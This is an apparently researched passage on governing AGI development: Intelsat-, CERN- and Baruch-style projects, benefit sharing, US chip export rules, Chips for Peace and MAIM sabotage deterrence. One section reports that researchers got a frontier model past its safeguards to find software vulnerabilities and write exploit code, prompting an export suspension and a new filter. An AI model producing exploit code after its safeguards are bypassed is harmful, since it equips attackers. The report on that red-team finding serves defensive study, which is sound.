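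Another reader asked whether the model would do harm if AGI were so hard to control that the world needed a long pause. Bostrom regards the model as a way to govern the development of AGI, and agrees that people who want to stop AGI completely should seek a different approach. Companies with millions of new shareholders might be harder to stop, since a pause would lower the value of many people's savings.

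### Whether the host would keep its word

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, with help from Britain and Canada. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the cooperation after the war unless both countries decided to end it. In 1946, the US Congress cut Britain off from the technology anyway, and Britain spent heavily to develop its own bomb.

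Bostrom uses this history to argue that foreign governments should trust property law more than international agreements. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can also sue under it.

A LessWrong reader replied that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still bought American assets and that the government could still borrow for 30 years at rates that weren't especially high by historical standards. But these rates mainly reflect whether investors expect Washington to repay its debts, so they are poor evidence about whether it would leave a foreign-owned company in control of a decisive weapon.

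Compensation also does less for a government than for an ordinary investor. In the 1870s, the United States seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which it had promised to the Sioux in a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A country that lost its votes in AGI Corp might also want them back rather than money. And if AGI had made the US government vastly richer, having to pay compensation would hardly deter it from seizing the company.

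Bostrom therefore suggests adding practical obstacles to a seizure. Influential shareholders at home and abroad would have personal reasons to oppose it. The company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold keys to the American ones. With nine governments and a threshold of four, for example, the computers would keep running only while at least four governments sent regular approval. Any six could stop them by withholding approval, but no single country could. The US government would have to agree to this arrangement while it still needed foreign investors, and it might later find a way to remove the locks.

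The Manhattan Project is a poor model for AGI in other respects too. The American government owned it, kept it secret and was the only customer for the weapon it produced. AI companies sell products to hundreds of millions of people and don't need government financing. The project is more useful as a warning about power, because only a few leaders in Congress knew about it, and Bostrom notes that Vice President Truman was not told until Roosevelt died.

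### How Intelsat worked

In 1961, two days after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he accepted two of their ideas, a moon landing and a global satellite network for telephone calls and television. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network, but its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations and served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted to win influence in poorer ones, so it set up a company called COMSAT and invited other countries to join the global network.

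In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, a consortium to own the satellite network. Members invested in it and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the earnings, free access to the technology and a chance to win contracts. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop it. By 1969, Intelsat's satellites reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

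Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But on important matters it also needed another 12.5% of the votes from its allies, which it couldn't get without some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions.

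The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States promised to renegotiate. A new agreement, in force from 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small. Competition from fibre-optic cables and other satellites later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

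Forethought concludes that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. It acknowledges that AGI would be worth far more than satellites and matter much more militarily, and that private companies now own the leading models and nearly all the chips. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in the 1960s, because it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position but might slow negotiations.

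The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part to copy. Intelsat's members could rely on it because they expected to become stronger over time. If AGI widened the American lead instead, Washington would have little reason to give up votes later.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by nine countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make essential contributions to chip production. Despite its chip factories, Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to take part, but it could join later. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could also join.

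Members would invest in the project and receive a share of its profits. They would need its permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the computing limit as technology improved. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three to ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt.

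Forethought wants the project to have a near-monopoly on AGI, at least briefly, so that it could slow down when a model looked dangerous, ban some uses and protect its models from theft. The project's large training runs would make AGI arrive sooner, but Forethought would accept that in exchange for the ability to pause and restart development.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders and other investors paid this in proportion to their shares, and the 10% of shares set aside for countries in general were free, the United States would owe about $578 billion and the other eight founders $167 billion together. If those eight split their part equally, New Zealand would owe $21 billion, roughly 8% of its annual output. Richer members would probably have to pay more and receive more votes in return.

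Countries outside the project could still benefit if they agreed not to train frontier models and did not attack members. Forethought calls these countries "in good standing". The project would give them cheap access to some models, let them trade in AI products, and promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive a tenth of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

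Dividing the profit equally among countries would produce some odd results. If the project made $2 trillion in annual profit and 195 countries qualified, the payments would look like this:

| Country | Approximate population | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | $13 |
| Malawi | 22 million | $36 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $51,000 |

The total would be $200 billion, somewhat more than the $170.8 billion that a single company with the same profit would owe under the Windfall Clause. Countries that kept training frontier models would receive nothing, and the project's members would stop trading AI products with them.

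Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries could shut them down with kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models and split the key so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock the models. This would make it harder for one government to take the technology for itself. But a data centre has to unlock a model to use it, so a government that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy.

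*An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, says in a footnote that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Under a milder option, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks AI's improvement of its own software may have less dramatic effects, and that companies may have enough commercial reason to work out how to make AI do what people intend.

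### Who could pass or block a decision

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would have 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. According to the *Forethought series*, an online summary of the research, the plan deliberately limits allies' influence to a small number of decisions, which should make it more acceptable to Washington and reduce bureaucracy.

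Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, whom the AI should serve, which laboratory to hire and whether a country is in good standing. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders would together hold 15, which would be just enough if they all agreed.

Shares owned by companies would change this calculation because they carry no votes, which increases every voting member's proportion of the total vote. It is also unclear from the proposal whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes.

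| Who holds the shares outside the founding group | US share of votes | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all 33%, with votes | 52% | No |
| Companies buy the 23% on sale, and the other 10% has votes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the other 10% has no votes | 77.6% | Yes |

Once owners without votes held 22% of the equity, the United States would have two thirds of the remaining votes and would not need allies' votes. It could reach that threshold by encouraging American companies to buy the shares for sale.

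As another safeguard, Forethought's main proposal requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four founders could therefore block one, even if together they held only 7.5% of the equity. But the draft treaty published with the proposal omits this rule. Without it, the allies' protection would depend on who bought the remaining shares.

The draft treaty would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, and governments would then negotiate a permanent one. If AI made progress ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, those five years would bring roughly fifty years of change. By then the United States might be strong enough to ignore the other governments or dictate the new terms.

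### Why AGI is not like particle physics

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is another common model for an international AI project. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 to do research that none of them could easily afford alone, and it now runs the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator. Each member state has one vote on the governing council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

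This openness would be dangerous in an AGI project. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from all over the world could prevent spies from stealing a model before anyone had made it safe. Stealing a physics result does little harm, but a government could use a stolen AGI to help it fight a war. CERN also has no commercial rivals with more money. Its yearly budget is between one and two billion dollars, less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend on equipment and buildings in an average day.

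An international project to build AGI, modelled on CERN, could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers. But creating it would not shut down companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Governments would also have to stop all competing work in their own countries, and if they were willing to do that, they might be willing to make other agreements.

### The Baruch Plan

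In June 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to factories that made bomb material. It would also inspect every country, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

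Baruch based his plan on an earlier American report but added a demand that the authority be able to punish violators quickly, and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations then. The Soviet Union could not, so it saw the veto as its main protection.

The order of the steps was just as hard to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its secret bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the Americans destroy their weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would then have lost its advantage without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Two weeks after Gromyko spoke, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

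In December, the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and Stalin may have been determined to have one whatever the Americans offered.

An AGI project would be easier to share than the bomb in one way, because its profits could reward a country for holding back, while a bomb earns no money. It would be harder to share in another way, because today's governments would have to give up systems whose power nobody can yet measure, whereas the Americans could offer to destroy bombs they had already built. Governments would also need reliable ways to check on one another, and a vote would be of little use to a country that knows it will always lose.

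### Comparing the designs

None of the designs is best in every respect.

| Design | Time needed | Room to slow down for safety | Who owns it | Who might gain too much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several open companies | Little, as it resembles today's system | Small, since each fears being overtaken | Anyone with savings | The company that pulls ahead |
| One open company | More, since it must absorb or outrun the others | Large if its lead is secure | Anyone with savings | Its founders or its host government |
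| Intelsat-style project | Probably years | Large if the monopoly holds | Founders, later investors and, in part, other countries | The United States |
| US government project | Depends on Congress and the president | Large if no other country is close | The US government | Whoever runs the project |
| United Nations project | Probably the longest | Large if every state takes part | All member states | No single country, at least at first |

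Intelsat's founders took only two years to get from an American law to an international agreement, but they had much less at stake than governments negotiating over AGI would. If AGI is two years away, improving the existing companies is the only realistic choice. If it is ten years away, or after a frightening accident, governments might manage something more ambitious. They could also combine the designs. For example, a treaty could protect AGI Corp's foreign shareholders, and the Intelsat-style project would already hire private companies to do the work.

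For safety, the number of serious competitors matters more than who owns the shares. A joint project that had to race against a Chinese one would be under much the same pressure as OpenAI is now. The joint project would also need staff whose job was to find problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development and is separate from the people who manage that risk. It also recommends that the project plan for emergencies, including stolen models and an attempt by its own leaders to seize power.

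A single project makes an attempt to seize power more tempting, because there would be less to stop its leaders if they succeeded. Forethought worries that the first AGI project could turn into a world government. It wants several democracies in charge, partly because few of their leaders are likely to want a dictatorship and because each country would insist on checks against the others. This is a good reason to prefer nine governments to one, but the checks in Forethought's plan apply only to major decisions, and a president who controlled half the data centres might ignore them. Several competing companies would spread power more widely, but competition would make it harder for any of them to wait.

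### The countries left outside

A coalition of democracies would probably be easier to form than a project that included China, and Forethought thinks it would govern AGI better. China might see it as nine countries, led by the United States, using their control of chip production to build a system that could defeat everyone else. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, the danger would grow as the project neared success, because China would have less and less time to stop it.

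The plan offers China fairly little for giving up its own frontier models. As a country in good standing, China would receive about 0.9% of the equity, mostly because of its large population. That share would be worth about $18 billion a year if the project earns $2 trillion, and it would fall just short of the 1% investment that Forethought requires for a seat on the governing board. The promise not to violate China's sovereignty would come from countries that could soon be strong enough to break it.

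China could join as a member and buy more. Even if it bought everything on sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, and it would need just over a third to block a major decision. For China to reach that threshold, the other members would have to give up almost 10 percentage points. If the United States gave up all of them, its share would fall to about 42.5%, and it would lose its majority on everyday decisions.

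## Sharing access to models, chips and expertise

A country with no shares or votes in an AGI project may still want to use what the project builds. Its hospitals could use the finished system, its companies could rent the chips, and its engineers could learn how to adapt the models. Governments and companies already share AI in these ways on a small scale. If the model runs on a server abroad, the provider can later cut off access, which it can't do with money it has already paid.

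### What can be shared, and why

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a country or company could share: money, access to finished AI systems, and the resources used to build them. These resources are compute, data, skilled people and information about training methods.

Researchers have identified three motives for sharing AI. One is economic development in poorer countries. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people without undue foreign influence. The third is geopolitical advantage, since a government can share AI to win allies, markets or support for its rules.

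The kind of AI access people want to share or receive depends on their motives. A charity that wants to reduce child deaths in Kenya might pay for a diagnostic app that runs on servers in Virginia. A Kenyan minister who cares about self-determination would rather have chips, and engineers who can build a model that works well in Swahili. An American official who wants Kenya's help against China might prefer the app, because Washington could threaten to switch it off. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who want self-determination see this leverage as a danger, while a government with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

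### What each channel gives the recipient

| Channel | What the recipient can do | What the giver can withdraw | What misuse becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Use the model and build applications on it | All further use, at any moment | Cyberattacks or weapons research that gets past the developer's filters |
| Open weights | Run, study and change the model on its own chips | Only future versions | The same, with the safeguards removed and no way to recall the model |
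| Rented compute | Run or train models in someone else's data centre | All further use | Training a dangerous model, or reselling capacity to a banned customer |
| Delivered chips | Run or train models in its own data centre | New chips, repairs and software updates | The same, and smuggling |
| Training of people | Build, adapt and inspect AI systems | Future courses, but not what people have learned | Experts may use their skills for weapons or surveillance |

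Hosted models are the easiest to share, but many people in poor countries can't afford heavy use of them. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies will cut prices much, since some developers already lose money and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the discount.

Governments could share compute by setting up a common pool, or by paying for developers in poorer countries to rent it. Renting lets the cloud company check what its customers are doing, for example by looking for the workload pattern of a large training run. Once chips are in another country's data centre, the supplier would need inspectors or monitoring devices built into the chips to check how they are used, and the built-in devices still require a lot of research.

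People trained in AI can leave the country that trained them. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A programme that trains engineers in Nairobi may end up supplying staff to San Francisco unless there are good jobs in Kenya. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital project, and the laboratory might provide some of those jobs.

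Models, chips and expertise are each much less useful without the others. A university with 1,000 advanced chips can do little with them if nobody there can program them. In 2023, only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, so cables and electricity may do more good at first than a better model, and they pose little danger.

### Independence and danger

The kinds of sharing that make a country most independent are also the hardest to reverse. If Kenya has a model's weights and enough chips to run it, no foreign official can shut down the system its hospitals use. But a criminal who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and ask for help making a virus. Keeping the model on the developer's servers lets the developer block the criminal, but it also lets the developer's government cut off Kenya's hospitals.

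This conflict hardly arises for a model that only reads X-rays, which a developer could safely give away permanently. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such narrow applications. AGI's safe uses are harder to separate from its dangerous ones, because the same system could do the work of a doctor or a weapons designer. A developer could offer a hosted version that refuses dangerous requests, but a recipient that wanted its own AGI would also receive the dangerous abilities.

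Sharing technology could also intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which help from the leader narrows the gap, which improves the laggard's chance of winning and tempts it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing profits is less likely to have this effect, unless the laggard spends the money on chips.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear technology posed a similar problem. A reactor can generate electricity, but it also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed to spread the peaceful uses while limiting the danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later.

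Some early suppliers of nuclear technology asked for little more than a promise of peaceful use. Canada helped India build a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on that understanding. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets out a stricter bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other members to help them obtain it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 can keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

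In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Bombs are also difficult to make, and American protection gave countries such as Japan and West Germany another reason to do without them.

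The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Many countries that kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons feel cheated, because the five recognised nuclear powers still have theirs more than fifty years after promising to pursue disarmament. Dennis and colleagues describe this inequality as increasingly contentious. A country asked to give up frontier AI in exchange for access to someone else's would have this precedent in mind.

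### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, applies the nuclear bargain to AI. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found an agreement that most other countries could join. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep high-risk systems away from countries outside the agreement.

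The three commitments are meant to support one another. If Brazil joined, for example, it would write the common safety standards into its law and monitor large data centres to find out who is training frontier models. Developers would test these models for dangerous abilities, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. In return, Brazil could choose from benefits such as cheap use of frontier models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help in adapting them, or cash. If experts from the international body or other members found that Brazil was breaking the rules, it could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

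The threat of expulsion depends on control of the chip supply. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic partners contributed more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The agreement might begin as a group that coordinates export controls, like the one Western countries used against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

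O'Keefe warns that the benefits must not let a country break the agreement and keep the technology. If members gave Brazil the weights of a frontier model and a building full of chips, expelling it later would achieve little. Reserved capacity in a data centre abroad would be safer for the other members, but it would make Brazil more dependent on them. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help write the terms from the start, which might make this dependence more tolerable.

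### Where the comparison fails

An AI model is much harder to keep track of than plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh it, and a country that gives it away no longer has it. But if a model's weights filled one terabyte, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours, and the owner would still have the original. An agreement has to prevent the first leak because nobody can collect the copies afterwards.

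Chips are more like uranium, since nobody can copy one over the internet. But O'Keefe calls this comparison imperfect too, because chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country can run power stations without bomb-grade uranium, but it would have trouble running modern AI for its banks, schools and laboratories without advanced chips.

Civilian and military work can also take place on the same machines. A data centre might translate school textbooks in the morning and train a hacking model at night, and an inspector who only counted the chips would not detect the change. Researchers have proposed ways for chips to produce proof of the work they have done without revealing secrets. These methods may take a long time to develop, as nuclear inspection took decades, and O'Keefe notes that nobody knows whether they would withstand a powerful government that wanted to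 cheat.

He also assumes that private companies do most of the development work and that governments regulate them honestly. A government that saw its leading developer as a military asset might regulate it leniently, and would be even less willing to let foreigners inspect a project it ran itself.

The threat of expulsion is weaker now than when O'Keefe wrote. A country cut off from American models can download a Chinese one that is, on average, only months behind. O'Keefe expected that China would seriously weaken the agreement if it developed an independent chip industry and did not join.

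### American chips, with conditions

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put a limited version of this bargain into American law. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India and Poland, could each buy chips up to a national limit. A company from the middle group could get more than six times its country's ordinary allowance if it met American conditions, which included reviewing its business with embargoed countries.

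The rule might have shown whether companies would accept such conditions in exchange for chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, recommended keeping some form of the country groups and using chips to make deals with undecided countries. It warned that too much control would shut American companies out of large markets.

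In July 2025, President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. That month CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, advised the government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. Critics of benefit sharing worry about creating this kind of dependence, which is close to being the policy's purpose.

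The sums provided were small, at least in the early years. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced American chips anywhere in the world, but could rent them from data centres in other countries. A guest on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded in January 2025, said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

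Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. For example, a data centre in Norway would need American permission to start renting them to a large Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

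Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, whoever the final customer is. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American company can therefore put chips in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. Brazilians might get the same computing power if an American company owns the chips, but they would have less control over it.

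The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain any licences they need, so its results are not yet known. It also formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including the control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new conditions are mostly about who uses the chips. A Malaysian data centre can satisfy them by turning away large Chinese customers, even if its other customers train dangerous models. Chips for Peace would also require such models to meet safety standards.

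### The suspension of June 2026

Until June 2026, American export controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

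Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. National Law Review's *Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic replied that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran that test itself, at a time when the researchers' claim was costing it money. It then trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than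 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

Customers in London and Nairobi lost access to a model for nearly three weeks through no fault of their own. India was cut off along with everyone else, despite being Anthropic's second-largest market according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

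The practical harm was probably limited, because few organisations could have depended on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's older ones still worked. A country that had run its hospitals on Fable 5 for ten years would have suffered far more. American customers also lost access this time, which gave them a reason to want the order lifted. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could exempt Americans and last longer.

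### What China and the United Nations have offered

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have already released open-weight models that recipients can keep, because a later order from Beijing couldn't remove the copies. But users have no guarantee of future versions, and the developers can't stop criminals from using the released models. The releases also give poorer countries a choice of suppliers without requiring any restraint in return.

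The Chinese government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Chinese contribution to global governance. The report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing, and favours a system centred on the United Nations. The organisation was still a proposal when the report appeared in November 2025, so it was much less useful to an engineer in a country such as Malawi than a model she could already download.

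The United States and China have both supported wider access to AI at the United Nations. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI for sustainable development and a Chinese one on "capacity-building", which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The UN has since decided to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and its Secretary-General has reported on ways to pay for capacity-building. Zeng and colleagues note that the financing options in that report are voluntary.

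The UN has provided some practical help, such as UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is to use AI, but its guidance and meetings don't provide countries with chips. Its main advantage is that poorer countries have a seat there. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the organisation, which found that the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none.

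### When access could reward restraint

Suppose a country gains 10 a year from access to a frontier model and loses 4 by accepting restraints in return, for a net gain of 6. If it could break the agreement and keep half the benefit, it would get 5, so it should comply. If it already had the weights and chips and could keep 80% of the benefit, it would get 8, so it should leave. In this example, the country is better off complying only if the provider can take back more than 40% of the benefit.

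The giver might also withdraw access from a country that has kept its promises. Suppose a year with such a cut-off is worth −10, because hospitals and companies suddenly lose a system they rely on. If the chance of a cut-off is u, the agreement is worth

10(1 − u) − 10u − 4 = 6 − 20u.

A country with no alternative should accept if u is below 30%. A country that could use a free open-weight model worth 5 without promising anything should accept only if u is below 5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the June suspension and the Chinese models are particularly awkward for Washington together. The suspension makes American access look less reliable, and the Chinese models give countries an alternative.

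The provider could reduce the risk by letting an independent panel decide whether a country has broken the agreement, and by promising a year's notice before any cut-off. The notice would give hospitals time to find another system, but it would also let a country that was using the model to attack power stations continue for a year. An exception for emergencies would prevent this, but a government could call almost anything an emergency. The panel might therefore allow an immediate suspension for a few days and require evidence before extending it.

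Such a bargain would appeal most to countries with no frontier project, which give up little by promising not to start one. Their cooperation can still be useful. Malaysia's data centres, for example, could help or hinder a Chinese developer. But the countries whose restraint matters most already have good models. China would gain little from access to an American system slightly better than its own, and it would have to trust the United States not to cut off that access. The two countries would need to reassure each other in other ways, which their talks on AI safety have barely begun to explore.

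A middle power might instead refuse because it could lose access faster than it could rebuild what it gave up. If Brazil closed a promising AI laboratory in exchange for access, its researchers would soon find jobs abroad. The United States could then end that access with a letter, and Brazil might need years to rebuild the team.

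## Agreements and threats that could restrain the race

Access to American models gives China little reason to slow down, because China has good models of its own. The United States could instead threaten China, and China could respond with its own threats. The two governments could also agree on limits for both countries, or the companies could slow down without waiting for either government.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

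Katzke and Futerman warn that a state close to superintelligence could provoke its rivals to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could restrain the race. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that a state that expects sabotage won't bid for dominance.

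MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks while its rival is still building its system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. In Tan's model, a state gains no safety by waiting because nothing stops its rival from deploying, but a reliable way to sabotage the rival would change that.

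For MAIM to work, each state must be able to see how far its rival has got and know roughly what would provoke an attack. The sabotage must also be effective without growing into a general war. The proposal therefore includes a ladder of responses, which starts with covert interference in a training run and rises to cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

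### Knowing when to strike

Hendrycks suggests as one possible trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that speaks only for its author, objects that this would be about the last point at which anyone could react. Progress towards it may also be gradual. Suppose AI does 50% of a laboratory's research in January and 5 percentage points more each month. By November it does all of the research, but no single month has given a rival a clear reason to attack.

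For MAIM to work, foreign spies would also have to detect a rival's progress toward dangerous AI. This is hard because even developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

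Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. Governments could also explain their limits in talks, or use small acts of sabotage as a warning. But a recursion, unlike a grid failure, might run inside a data centre for some time before a foreign government found out. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave little time to confirm a report, let alone negotiate.

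### Whether sabotage would work

The best-known act of technical sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but MIRI estimates that it affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack on a training run may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. In the war games the essay's author has watched, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them, though the author admits the sample is small.

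Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja still consider frontier AI development vulnerable, because its data centres are hard to put underground given their size and heat, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years.

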